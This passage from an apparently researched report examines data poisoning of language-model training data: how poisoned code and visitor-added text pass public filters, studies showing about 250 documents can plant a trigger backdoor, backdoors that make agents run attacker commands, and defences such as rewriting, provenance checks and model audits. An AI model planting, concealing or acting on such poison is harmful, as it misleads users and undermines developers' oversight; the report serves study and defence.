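The results for code were more worrying. StarCoder2's pipeline kept 93.6 per cent of Poison Fountain's code, compared with 95.0 per cent of unfiltered code from GitHub. Checking by hand, the researchers found defects in 66.5 per cent of all the code samples and 65.2 per cent of those the pipeline kept. The pipeline removed almost none of the errors because it does not test whether a program does what it should.

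However, StarCoder2 learned from files in public code repositories, whereas Poison Fountain delivers its code through web pages. The 93.6 per cent figure applies only if somebody first uploads the code to a repository, which the researchers assumed but did not observe. All ten Poison Fountain code documents in Common Crawl also passed the pipeline, but the pipeline would not normally have processed them because they were web pages. The assumption is plausible, as at least one tool already automates the uploading. The researchers did not test that tool, since doing so would have meant creating accounts and uploading repositories themselves.

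These filters also pass other kinds of poisoned data at about the same rate as clean data. Zhang and colleagues compared poisoned data from three published attacks that had worked on models in earlier experiments with clean versions of the same data. The pass rates never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points.

The researchers also had six language models look for the errors, using the same instructions as the human checkers. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the humans agreed with one another at 0.92, but the models agreed with the humans at only 0.16 to 0.57. Stronger models may do better, and a developer can also run code to see whether it works, but doing either across trillions of tokens would be expensive.

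The study covers only public pipelines, and the largest companies use their own. Zhang and colleagues also did not train a model on the material, so their pass rates measure how much poisoned material might get into a corpus, not how it would affect a model.

### Text on other people's pages

An outsider can publish corrupted text without owning a website, because many sites let visitors add text. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often such text would reach a training corpus. They simulated the process on stored pages to avoid harming real sites.

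They multiplied the chances of getting through three stages. Of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, 3.4 per cent appeared to accept text from visitors. When software reduced those pages to plain text, 71.9 per cent of the added passages remained. The filters behind Olmo 3's training data then kept 5.5 per cent of the documents that still contained an added passage. The overall chance for a page picked at random is therefore

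0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013,

or about 1 in 750.

Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13 per cent of Common Crawl would be more documents than Wikipedia contributes to Olmo 3's data (0.067 per cent). But an attacker would reach that total only by adding text to every suitable page in the archive. A smaller campaign would poison proportionally fewer documents.

The estimate may also be too high, because the researchers could not see all the defences that websites use against automated posting. It rests on one public pipeline, and a company with stricter filters would admit less. However, the filters kept 7.2 per cent of pages with ordinary text from visitors, not much more than the share of poisoned pages they kept, and the researchers did not consider the difference significant. As in the study by Zhang and colleagues, the filters removed a lot of material without singling out the poison.

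Graf and colleagues also tested online advertisements, which put an outsider's words on many pages, and found that none of the advertising text appeared in the stored pages. Some developers use a language model to rewrite web text before training. The researchers found that this rewriting removed some kinds of poison but left much of another kind intact.

This method is more like spam than like the campaigns of artists and website owners, because it involves adding text to strangers' sites, probably automatically.

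### What the companies disclose

The largest developers say they filter their data, but give few details. In its training summary for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says it filters public datasets for quality and safety and removes duplicates. It says it may use keyword rules, classifiers and comparison with known files to find illegal material. In the system card for its GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI mentions "rigorous filtering to maintain data quality" but does not describe the method.

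Anthropic and Google describe their filtering just as briefly. Anthropic mentions "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification" in its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, lists duplicate removal, safety filtering and quality filtering, which is partly meant to make training data more reliable. None of the three companies' summaries mentions a check for deliberate poisoning.

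That silence is weak evidence that they have no such check. The summaries follow the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which has sections on copyright and illegal content but none on poisoning. It has an optional space for other information about data processing, but all three companies left it empty or marked it as not applicable. Companies also have a good reason to keep their defences secret, since a published filter is easier to evade.

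Some of the checks that AI developers describe would probably catch part of the poison. OpenAI (2025) says that it excludes websites known for spam, illegal content or harmful material. A tarpit with thousands of meaningless pages might well count as spam. Blocking a whole site works even if its text is convincing, but it would miss sites whose owners quietly take part in the poisoning.

Licensed data is harder for outsiders to corrupt because it doesn't come from the open web. Anthropic has commercial licences for text and images, and OpenAI has partnerships that can include access to non-public archives. Google obtains private datasets on subjects such as mathematics and scientific reasoning, but doesn't name them. None of these companies says what proportion of its training data comes from such sources. They also don't explain in their summaries how they check what suppliers send them,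 so a licence is at best indirect evidence that the data is clean.

By early December 2026, AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a running assessment, had found 80 summaries and listed 46 models that seemed to need one but had none. For usefulness, it gave a D+ to the summaries for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 and a C to the one for Gemini 3 Pro. Some much smaller developers received an A+, so more informative summaries are possible. The EU's AI Office is investigating whether companies have complied, and those that haven't could face fines.

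The summaries do contain dates, which help narrow down which models Poison Fountain could have reached. Google gives January 2025 as the knowledge cut-off for Gemini 3 Pro, almost a year before the project appeared, although it says it may update models later. Months after Poison Fountain appeared, OpenAI and Anthropic were still crawling the web for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. Both companies also used Common Crawl, which stored Poison Fountain documents in the first half of 2026. Some of this material could therefore have got into either model's training data, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

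The amount would probably have been tiny. If the 14 documents in Common Crawl averaged 1,000 tokens each and all survived filtering, they would make up about one token in 700 million of a 10-trillion-token corpus. The companies' crawlers may have collected more, or their filters may have removed all of it. OpenAI and Anthropic could find out by searching their stored data for the pages that Zhang and colleagues identified, but neither company's summary mentions such a search.

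## How many poisoned documents does it take to plant a hidden behaviour?

Until late 2025, researchers generally assumed that an attacker needed a fixed share of a model's pretraining data to plant a backdoor in it. On this view, the largest models would be the hardest to poison, because they are trained on the most text. An attacker who needed 0.1 per cent would have to supply 100 million tokens for a corpus of 100 billion, and 10 billion tokens for a corpus of 10 trillion.

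The 0.1 per cent figure comes from Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They trained models with between about 600 million and 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, post-trained them on clean data, and tested four planted behaviours. Three still had a measurable effect: writing gibberish after a trigger, repeating confidential instructions after a trigger, and, with no trigger, favouring a particular product or false claim. The fourth, obeying harmful requests after a trigger, did not measurably survive. Gibberish was the easiest to plant, and it still worked when only 0.001 per cent of the data, or one million tokens, was poisoned.

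Zhang, Rando and colleagues thought an attacker could realistically poison 0.1 per cent of a model's training data through Wikipedia alone. Wikipedia supplied 4.3 per cent of the training data for an early Olmo model, so vandalism on the scale that Carlini and colleagues thought possible would have poisoned about 0.27 per cent of the total. Wikipedia makes up a much smaller share of the data for the later Olmo 3, so the same vandalism would poison only about 0.004 per cent of its documents.

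Every model in the 2024 study was trained on the same amount of text, so raising the share of poisoned documents always raised their number as well. The researchers therefore could not tell whether the share or the number mattered.

### The 250-document result

In October 2025, a team from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), which separated the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the training data. The team trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They gave each size about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the larger models saw far more clean text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500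 poisoned documents into each corpus at random points. They also trained the 600-million and 2-billion models on half and double the usual amount of text. This made 24 combinations, each run three times.

The planted behaviour was again to produce gibberish after a trigger. To measure it, the researchers had each model continue 300 passages of ordinary text, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, so random words score very high. A rise of more than 50 with the trigger meant noticeable damage.

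With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size ended training with a rise of more than 200, but none acquired the backdoor with 100 documents.

| Model size (parameters) | Training text (tokens) | Share taken up by 250 documents | Result with 100 documents | Result with 250 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | No backdoor | Backdoor |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | No backdoor | Backdoor |
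| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | No backdoor | Backdoor |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | No backdoor | Backdoor |

The poisoned documents averaged about 1,680 tokens, so for the largest model the calculation is:

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016 per cent

The share of poisoned documents was more than 20 times smaller for the largest model than for the smallest, but the backdoor was no weaker. In the charts Anthropic published with the study, 250 documents had the weakest effect on the smallest model. The charts also help explain why 100 documents failed. The trigger had little effect until the models had trained on between 100 and 250 poisoned documents, and then its effect grew quite abruptly.

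Souly and colleagues repeated the test with another behaviour, in which a trigger made the model switch from English to German. To save money, they resumed training Pythia, a public model with 6.9 billion parameters, from halfway through. They varied the share of poisoned data from 0.1 to 5 per cent, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on.

Fine-tuning, the part of post-training in which a model imitates example answers, gave similar results. The researchers trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The number of poisoned examples required changed little when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service. In that model, the switch to German worked more than 80 per cent of the time once the data contained between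 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the whole set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

These numbers also depend on how the developer trains the model. In one set of GPT-3.5 runs, lowering the learning rate, which controls how far each example moves the weights, raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90. The figure of 250 therefore applies to one simple behaviour and one way of training, and the threshold might be higher or lower for a different developer.

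### Why the number can matter more than the share

A backdoor's trigger rarely or never appears in ordinary text, so clean documents contain almost no examples of the trigger followed by a normal sentence. Adding another billion clean documents therefore does little to counteract the poisoned ones. The poisoned documents all push the weights in the same direction, and their effects add up.

For a false claim about a familiar subject, however, the poisoned documents' share of the training data would probably matter a great deal. If 250 pages stated that Paris was in Germany, they would compete with a vast number of pages that place it in France.

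Souly and colleagues suggest another reason, that larger models need fewer examples to learn something, which could offset any dilution from the extra clean text. The equation they fitted to their Llama results implies that with a hundred times as much clean data, an attacker would need only three or four more poisoned examples for the same rate of success. They warn that other equations could fit the data about as well, so this is better evidence of a weak relationship than of an exact one.

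The rule does not cover every kind of poisoning. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes a way of planting opinions through fine-tuning data. The attack's success depended on the share of the data that was poisoned. It survived every data-cleaning method tested, although audits of the finished model sometimes caught it.

### What opponents of AI can infer from it

It is tempting to conclude that 250 web pages could ruin a leading chatbot. The experiments do not support this.

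The backdoored models worked normally unless someone entered the trigger. On eight standard tests of language and reasoning, the poisoned Pythia model scored within one percentage point of the original. This helps an attacker who wants to stay hidden, but not a protester who wants the product to fail in public.

The one use such a protester might have for a trigger is to put it on a website, so that a model would break down when it retrieved the page. Both Anthropic and Zhang, Rando and colleagues mention this possibility. It would protect the site's content more than it would damage the model. It would work only on models that had already learned the trigger, whereas a site owner can block a company's crawlers today.

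The 250 documents also all taught the same behaviour. A campaign that publishes 250 different errors shows a model each error only once, which is roughly how Poison Fountain works. Its material might still make models worse in general, but the backdoor experiments did not test that.

The researchers also put their documents straight into the training data, which an outsider cannot do. Graf and colleagues estimated that about 1 in 750 texts added to random web pages would reach the training data. At that rate, an outsider would need to add text to nearly 190,000 pages to get 250 documents in. Anthropic argues that getting material into a training set was always the main obstacle for attackers, because someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer.

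The largest gap is in scale. GPT-6 Astra learned from more than 10 trillion tokens, about 40 times as many as the largest model in the study, and 420,000 poisoned tokens would be less than one in every 23 million of them. The attack did not become less successful as the models grew, which is some reason to expect that the number of poisoned documents needed would stay small for a model of that size, but no published experiment has tested this. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) makes the same point and adds that producing gibberish is a much simpler behaviour than stealing data. Anthropic likewise says that earlier researchers found it harder to make a model write insecure code or ignore its safety rules.

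The finding means that planting a backdoor would not take a mass movement, because one person could write 250 documents in a short time. Most subscribers to a forum like r/poisonai would add nothing to the attempt. But even if the documents reached the training data, the backdoor would have to survive the rest of the training pipeline.

### Whether the backdoor survives further training

Souly and colleagues did not post-train their 72 models, so their main result describes models that no company would release without further training. In smaller experiments, they tested whether the hidden behaviour survived further training on clean data. As they continued pretraining the poisoned Pythia model on clean text, the switch to German slowly became less reliable, at a rate that varied between runs. With Llama, they put all the poisoned examples at the start of fine-tuning and followed them with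 clean ones. After about 100,000 clean examples, the trigger almost never worked.

They also imitated safety training, using German questions with English answers. About 100 of these examples cut the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30 per cent, and similar training brought it almost to zero in Pythia. This test favoured the defender, because the examples taught the models the opposite of the planted behaviour, and a real developer would not know what an attacker had planted. But normal safety training covers many obvious kinds of bad behaviour, such as helping with crimes, so it might weaken a backdoor of that kind by accident.

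More recent results are less reassuring. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that a backdoor planted in pretraining can survive a complete post-training process on only clean data. It also found that the backdoor can make an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer, run a command the attacker chose.

The models had at most 4 billion parameters. In the main experiments, poison made up 0.1 per cent of the data, or about 240 times as many tokens as in the 250-document result, and the effect was much weaker with less poison. These experiments therefore do not show that 250 documents can take control of an agent.

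The evidence on model size is mixed. Hu and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable, and they expect the same of the largest commercial models. Graf and colleagues, who planted preferences with no trigger, found that larger models lost more of the effect in fine-tuning. Their largest model had only 1.3 billion parameters, so neither result is much evidence about a model like GPT-6 Astra.

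### Rewriting the training data

Developers who already use a language model to rewrite their web text for quality may get some protection from backdoors with little extra effort. The rewriting should keep the useful meaning while breaking up the exact wording that a backdoor relies on.

Graf and colleagues tested this on web documents they had poisoned, using GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model. Rewriting removed the gibberish from about 99 per cent of the documents that contained it. However, about two-thirds of the documents with a planted claim, such as that one company's products are better than another's, still made the claim afterwards. This is expected, since a good paraphrase keeps a sentence's meaning whether or not it is true.

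*Be Kind, Rewrite* (Halloran and Bhatt, 2026) compared several ways to defend fine-tuning data against five kinds of backdoor in four models. With no defence, the triggers produced harmful answers 74.6 per cent of the time on average. Rewriting the data reduced this to 40.2 per cent, or to 30.7 per cent when the rewriting model could also see similar examples known to be harmless.

That is a large improvement, but a backdoor that works three times in ten is still a serious fault. In a timing test, the method added 38.5 per cent to the total running time. A rival defence that screens the model's words as it writes took about seven times as long as using no defence, and the attacks still worked 49 per cent of the time. Rewriting a fine-tuning set also takes much less work than rewriting trillions of tokens of web text, and the better version of the method requires examples the developer already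 trusts.

### Checking where the data came from

Filters that judge only the text of a document have had limited success. Reese and colleagues describe research on preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Poisoning 0.5 per cent of the data could cause harmful behaviour, and simple searches for unusual examples did not prevent it.

Developers can also consider where a document comes from. Graf and colleagues suggest handling visitors' comments separately from the main text of a page, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, and comparing copies of a page from different dates to see what strangers have added. Website owners could help by requiring accounts or limiting how fast people can post. Hu and colleagues suggest preferring trusted sources and giving less weight to anonymous web text.

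These checks would be less useful against a protester who owns an established website and quietly adds poisoned text to it. They could also exclude useful text, because much of what is useful on the web, including most technical help and discussion, comes from people nobody has vetted.

Hu and colleagues worry that because a small amount of poison is enough, a filter would have to catch nearly all of it. The share it must catch depends on how much the attacker published. If 250 poisoned documents reached the raw data and the filters removed 60 per cent, the remaining 100 would have been too few to affect any of the 72 models in the 2025 study. An attacker could respond by publishing more, but a larger campaign is easier to notice, and an outside attacker can't see how many documents survived the filters.

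### Further clean training

Training on clean data after the poisoning is the easiest defence, since developers post-train their models anyway. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers planted a backdoor during fine-tuning in models of up to 8 billion parameters. After clean preference training, the models behaved much the same with the trigger as without it. But Hu and colleagues found that the same kind of training left their backdoor almost unchanged, and Reese and colleagues cite work in which backdoors resisted several standard kinds of safety training.

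The difference may arise because clean training works best when it addresses the planted behaviour directly. The backdoor in the *Sequential Data Poisoning* experiment concerned harmful requests, and the clean data showed safe answers to such requests. If this explanation is right, a developer cannot rely on ordinary post-training to remove a behaviour that nobody thought to address in it.

### Testing the finished model

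Ordinary performance tests are close to useless for finding a backdoor, because the model passes them. Having the model write a lot of text and looking for anything strange isn't much better. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), researchers had a model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter write 512 short texts without a prompt, and only one had anything to do with the planted behaviour. That text stood out clearly when they scored all 512 with a method that compares the model with another one, so a developer with a suitable comparison model may have a better chance of finding a backdoor.

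Another approach is to examine the weights. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) found that a statistical check could pick out part of a trigger from a fine-tuned model without running the model or knowing that a backdoor existed. An attacker who prepared for the check could defeat it, and it then failed on all 16 models. This required control of the fine-tuning, which an insider might have but someone who only publishes web pages does not.

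Developers could also plant harmless backdoors in their own large training runs, at different poisoning rates, and see which survive to the end of training, as Zhang, Rando and colleagues suggest. They could then learn whether the 250-document result holds for their largest models, which outsiders can't afford to test, and whether their detection methods find a known backdoor.

Anthropic thinks poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because the attacker has to choose the poisoned documents first and the developer can study both the data and the model afterwards. Artists who cloak their pictures have the same disadvantage. The developer still has to find a rare trigger among trillions of tokens, but finding one example may be enough, because the developer can then search the data for every other document that contains the trigger and block it in users' requests.

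Hu and colleagues recommend checking what an agent does as well as what its model learned. A company can run the agent in an isolated environment, give it only the permissions it needs, and require a person to approve risky commands. These measures can stop a harmful command even if nobody has discovered the trigger, and they also protect against an agent's own dangerous mistakes.

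## Could a mass campaign make a frontier model worse overall?

Most opponents of AI who poison data want the finished model to be less useful to everyone. A mass campaign is unlikely to do this to a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time), because it would have to corrupt far more of the training data than a backdoor requires. Almost no clean text counteracts the documents that plant a backdoor, but a model learns to answer ordinary questions from millions of clean documents, and the poisoned text would have to counteract their combined effect.

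### What random noise does to a model

Researchers have mostly studied general degradation by adding random noise to training data and measuring the model's loss, which shows how badly it predicts text. The model reads a passage it has not seen before and, at each point, gives a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average, over the whole passage, of

−ln(probability given to the token that actually came next).

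A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0. *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* (Peng and Jin, 2025) reports a loss of 2.87 for a version of GPT-2, a small early model from OpenAI. This means the model typically gave the correct token, out of some 50,000 possible tokens, a probability of about 5.7 per cent.

Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, trained models of the same kind on 8 billion tokens of web text. They mixed in random tokens, to imitate the gibberish that crawlers collect from broken websites, until noise made up 1, 5 or 20 per cent of the data. Loss on clean text rose by 0.2 per cent with 5 per cent noise, and by only about 1 per cent with 20 per cent noise. A 1 per cent rise from a loss of 2.87 would reduce the probability a model typically gives the correct token from 5.7 to 5.5 per cent.

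The noise had little effect on practical tests either. On four text-classification tasks, the models scored 71.2 per cent on average after clean training and 71.3 per cent after training with 20 per cent noise. But loss does not fully measure quality. With a different kind of random noise, accuracy fell by about 1.5 per cent even though the loss was lower.

Ru and colleagues think noise does little harm because it looks nothing like real text. A model can learn that gibberish follows gibberish without changing what it predicts after an English sentence, much as it can learn French without getting worse at English.

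Noise does more damage when it is inside real sentences. When Peng and Jin corrupted half the tokens that their model was learning to predict, its loss rose from 2.87 to 3.59, even though they trained it for longer so that it learned from as much correct text as before. That increase, which they call modest, halves the typical probability of the correct token, to about 2.8 per cent. Image generators did much worse. After training with half the labels wrong, a small generator produced a picture that matched the requested label 41 per cent of the time, compared with 94 per cent after clean training. Artists who poison pictures may therefore have a better chance of doing general damage than people who poison text, though they would still have to affect a large share of the data.

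More recent work has found larger effects in text models, along with a remedy that takes little extra training. In *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data*, Guo, Peng and colleagues (2026) replaced 15 per cent of the training text for a 1-billion-parameter model with random tokens. On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the model's perplexity rose from 114 to 160. They then briefly trained another model on artificial sequences before training it on real text. With the same 15 per cent noise, its perplexity was 94, better than the untreated model achieved with no noise. The noise still did some harm, because a model with both the warm-up and clean data reached 77.

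Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, argued that with enough computing power, it is best not to filter training data at all. They added web documents with the words in random order to a small sample of Common Crawl. After enough training, a model with 330 million parameters did better with this junk than without it, except when there was eight times as much junk as original text. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did worse with any amount of junk. A shuffled document about France still puts "Paris" near "France", so a large enough model can learn something from it.

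However, developers are not about to stop filtering. Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on an entire unfiltered archive of 240 trillion tokens might become worthwhile at about 10^30 calculations. By the usual rule of thumb for training compute, that is nearly 900,000 times what the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 needed for pretraining.

There is also evidence that noise can ruin a training run. In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) trained models with 480 million to 5.2 billion parameters, repeating each set-up 20 times. No run failed on clean data, but some runs with noise diverged, meaning that the loss rose sharply and stayed high. Larger models diverged more often, especially those with many layers. One 35-layer model diverged in 15 per cent of runs when only 5 per cent of its data was noise.

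This is the best reason to doubt that size protects a model. But the researchers chose the most disruptive noise they had found, and 5 per cent of a 10-trillion-token corpus would be 500 billion tokens. A diverging run is also very easy to notice.

### The scale of the task

In the 250-document experiment, Souly and colleagues used 420,000 poisoned tokens to plant a backdoor in a model that learned from 260 billion. Making 20 per cent of the same corpus noise would take far more:

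0.20 × 260,000,000,000 = 52,000,000,000 tokens

52,000,000,000 ÷ 420,000 ≈ 124,000

A campaign would therefore need about 124,000 times as much material. If the result from Ru and colleagues held at this scale, that material would raise the loss by about 1 per cent. The comparison is rough, because they used much smaller models and only 8 billion tokens.

Twenty per cent of a 10-trillion-token corpus is 2 trillion tokens, or about 1.2 billion documents of the length Souly and colleagues used. If the 45,000 subscribers to r/poisonai divided the work equally, each would have to get more than 26,000 documents through curation.

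Software can generate endless pages, but crawlers collect only some of them. Zhang and colleagues found that Common Crawl stored only 495 documents from the tarpit Nepenthes in the six months they checked.

### Why plausible errors could do more damage

These figures may understate how well poisoning can work, because protesters don't have to use random noise. Poison Fountain's code and text look normal, so a model cannot distinguish them from other training data as easily as it can gibberish. If the model learns the mistakes they contain, it may repeat those mistakes when answering ordinary questions.

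Training gives a model no direct way to tell which statements are true. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models on 5,000 mathematics problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model with no preference would give each version half the probability. When the wrong solutions contained random errors, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct version 59 per cent. When the wrong solutions all followed the same false rule, it gave the correct version 49 per cent, so it had no preference for the truth. However, a different false rule did lose to the correct one, and Krestnikov could not fully explain why.

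These results suggest that a mass campaign would have trouble being both broad and consistent. If participants each publish their own mistakes, they cover many subjects, but the mistakes are inconsistent and a model may partly disregard them. Repeating the same falsehood gives the model something consistent to learn, but only about one subject. Krestnikov's experiment also used one false solution for every true one, whereas true claims about a familiar subject would heavily outnumber a campaign's false ones.

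A 2025 study of medical misinformation by Alber and colleagues in *Nature Medicine* provides the strongest evidence that a small share of plausible falsehood can do real damage to a model. AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient-safety site, summarised it in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025). According to TechSpot, the researchers chose 60 topics from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications in the Pile, a public training dataset. They replaced 0.5 or 1 per cent of the material on one of the three fields with convincing false articles written by GPT-3.5. The resulting models gave more false answers about the targeted topics and more harmful answers about other medical subjects.

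The researchers then reduced the amount of poison. When misinformation made up only 0.001 per cent of the training data, more than 7 per cent of the model's answers still contained incorrect information. The poison may not have caused all of these errors, since models trained on clean data also make medical mistakes. But the poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on five standard medical tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have missed the problem. Changing the model's instructions and training it further to follow instructions did not fix the problem.

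Alber and colleagues calculated that a similar attack on Llama 2, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens of training data, would take 40,000 articles, which would cost less than $100 to write. They did not carry out this attack. The estimate depends on the articles reaching the training data and having the same effect in a much larger model.

The researchers also developed a defence that checks the model's answers instead of its training data. It picks out medical terms and compares what the model says about them with a database of established medical relationships. NYU Langone, the researchers' hospital system, reports that the method caught 91.9 per cent of harmful answers (its sensitivity). This figure does not measure false alarms. The method also needs a reliable database, which exists for drugs and diseases but not for most topics people ask chatbots about.

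The medical result weakens the argument that developers will notice any damage worth worrying about, but it does not show that a campaign could make a model worse overall. In a 10-trillion-token corpus, 0.001 per cent is 100 million tokens. If every field needed the same share, a campaign against a thousand fields would have to supply 100 billion tokens of convincing false text, or 1 per cent of the corpus. That number might be somewhat lower because the damage spread to other medical subjects. A campaign against a single field, such as medicine, would be much more feasible, but the model would still be useful for nearly everything else, and the people most likely to suffer would be those who asked it about their health.

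### What a small, coordinated group can achieve

Small groups sometimes have a large influence on machine learning. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) works out when this should happen. It considers a company that trains a model on data from many people, some of whom agree to change their data in the same way. The group might want the model to link a signal, such as an unusual detail in a document, with an answer it has chosen.

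For an ideal classifier, a group controlling this share of the data is large enough to succeed:

α = Δξ ÷ (1 − S + Δξ)

Here α is the group's share of the data, S is the success rate it wants, and ξ is the share of ordinary data that already contains the signal. Δ measures, from 0 to 1, how strongly that data favours a different answer. The group's examples only have to outweigh the ordinary examples that contain the same signal, so a small group can succeed if its signal is rare.

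Suppose the group wants to succeed 90 per cent of the time and Δ is 1, the hardest case. If one in 10,000 ordinary examples contains the signal, the group needs about 0.1 per cent of the data. If every example contains it, the closest equivalent to changing the model's answers in general, the group needs 91 per cent. The formula gives a size that is sure to be enough, so a smaller group might succeed. But a classifier that always chooses the most common answer will not change its answer until false examples outnumber true ones.

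The researchers tested the theory on almost 30,000 freelancers' résumés, using a small language model that assigned skills to each one. When group members could change both their résumés and the attached skills, they controlled the model's answers with fewer than 125 résumés, or less than 0.5 per cent of the training data. When they could change only the text, they needed between 1 and 5 per cent of the data to get their chosen skill onto the model's list, and even then they could not reliably get it ranked first.

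In both cases, success meant the model gave the chosen answer when the signal was present, which is much closer to a backdoor than to general degradation. Hardt and colleagues also proved, for one broad class of simpler models, that a group can steer a company more easily towards a model that already fits the ordinary data well. A model that is bad at everything fits that data badly, so it is among the hardest targets to reach.

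The theory assumes that the company trains on whatever it receives without reacting, and that the members follow a common plan. But developers can filter what protesters post to the web and respond in other ways, and the protesters do not all want the same thing. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, a later paper, extends the theory to several groups acting at once and finds that their sizes and how closely their aims align both matter. Illustrators who want their pictures left alone, Poison Fountain's developer and people posting jokes about rabies may all be poisoning data without adding to one another's efforts.

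Recruitment is another difficulty. Hardt and colleagues suppose that taking part has a cost c, and that people who stay out still enjoy a fraction γ of the benefit S(α). A self-interested person then joins only if

S(α) − c > γS(α).

On a freelancing site, members might get most of the benefit themselves, so γ could be low. But if a campaign made ChatGPT worse, everyone who wanted that result would get it whether or not they had helped. γ would then be 1, and no self-interested person would join, however large the campaign became. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) also lists free-riding among the problems that researchers have found in this kind of collective action. People may still join a protest movement out of conviction or enjoyment, but those motives are more likely to sustain a few thousand people than the numbers needed here.

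### How a developer could respond

A general decline would show up in the tests that developers run during training, either as a higher loss than in earlier runs or as scores that stopped improving as expected. Zhang, Garg and colleagues also found that runs ruined by noise look different internally from runs ruined by too high a learning rate, so a developer can tell whether to clean the data or lower the learning rate. Standard tests are much less reliable at detecting errors in a single field, as the medical study showed.

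Returning to a saved version of the model works well if the damage began at a particular point in training. It helps less if poisoned pages are mixed evenly through the training data, because almost every saved version will have been trained on some of them. The developer would then have to restart training without those pages, though it could keep selling its previous model in the meantime.

Further training on clean data would be cheaper, but it may not repair all the damage. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (2025), researchers further trained four existing models on posts from Twitter/X. As the share of junk posts rose from 0% to 100%, the score on one reasoning test fell from 72.1 to 57.2. Later training on clean data recovered only part of the loss. A protest campaign could not supply nearly as large a share of a frontier model's data, but the result is a reason to prefer an undamaged snapshot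 where one exists.

A developer that can identify the source of the poison can exclude that source. Mohri and colleagues point out that the public dataset DCLM-Baseline keeps only about 1 per cent of its raw web text and still contains 3.8 trillion tokens. Developers can also use older copies of the web. The 240-trillion-token archive that Mohri and colleagues sampled contains only pages from before 2023, so it predates Nightshade, Nepenthes and Poison Fountain. A model trained only on that archive would lack information about later events, but a company could add recent material from publishers it trusts or have the model look things up.

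If large models can benefit from poor-quality text, companies may loosen their filters, which would let in more poison. Mohri and colleagues acknowledge that someone could construct harmful data, such as false text that looks just like good text, but they did not find large amounts of it in Common Crawl. A campaign that added large amounts of such text would give companies a reason to keep their filters.

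Developers can also rely less on the open web by using licensed data or text from other models. But a publisher's archive costs money and may contain errors. A model that writes training text can pass on its mistakes, and Ru and colleagues cite research in which models deteriorated after repeated training on model-written text.

Tasks with checkable answers are harder to poison from outside. If a company trains a model to write programs and rewards it only when the programs pass good tests, bad habits learned from faulty web code should reduce its reward, and training should weaken them. This works for mathematics and much of programming, but not for history or legal advice, where no program can check the answer.

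Even without such checks, post-training can tolerate some errors. In *Shape of Thought* (2025), researchers fine-tuned models on worked solutions to reasoning problems. When a quarter of the solutions were badly flawed, accuracy fell by 5 percentage points compared with training on solutions that reached the right answer. Accuracy declined steadily as the flawed share grew, but by no more than 9 points even when every solution was flawed.

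### Who would suffer most

Academic groups and small open projects have fewer of these options. They often depend on public datasets and public filters. Those filters let through most of Poison Fountain's code, and one let through half its text. These groups usually cannot buy archives from publishers or hire experts to write examples. A university that had spent its whole budget on one training run could not afford to repeat it. Junk data also harmed small models most in the experiments by Mohri and colleagues, although larger models were more likely to diverge in those by Zhang, Garg and colleagues.

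Many small developers avoid the problem by starting from a model that someone else has already pretrained, which new web pages cannot damage. Small developers who pretrain their own models on public data are the most exposed. Some of them do it so that outsiders can study how AI works, and they publish their data, which makes the poison easier to find. A successful campaign might therefore do more harm to public research than to OpenAI or Google, and make the largest companies' private data more valuable.

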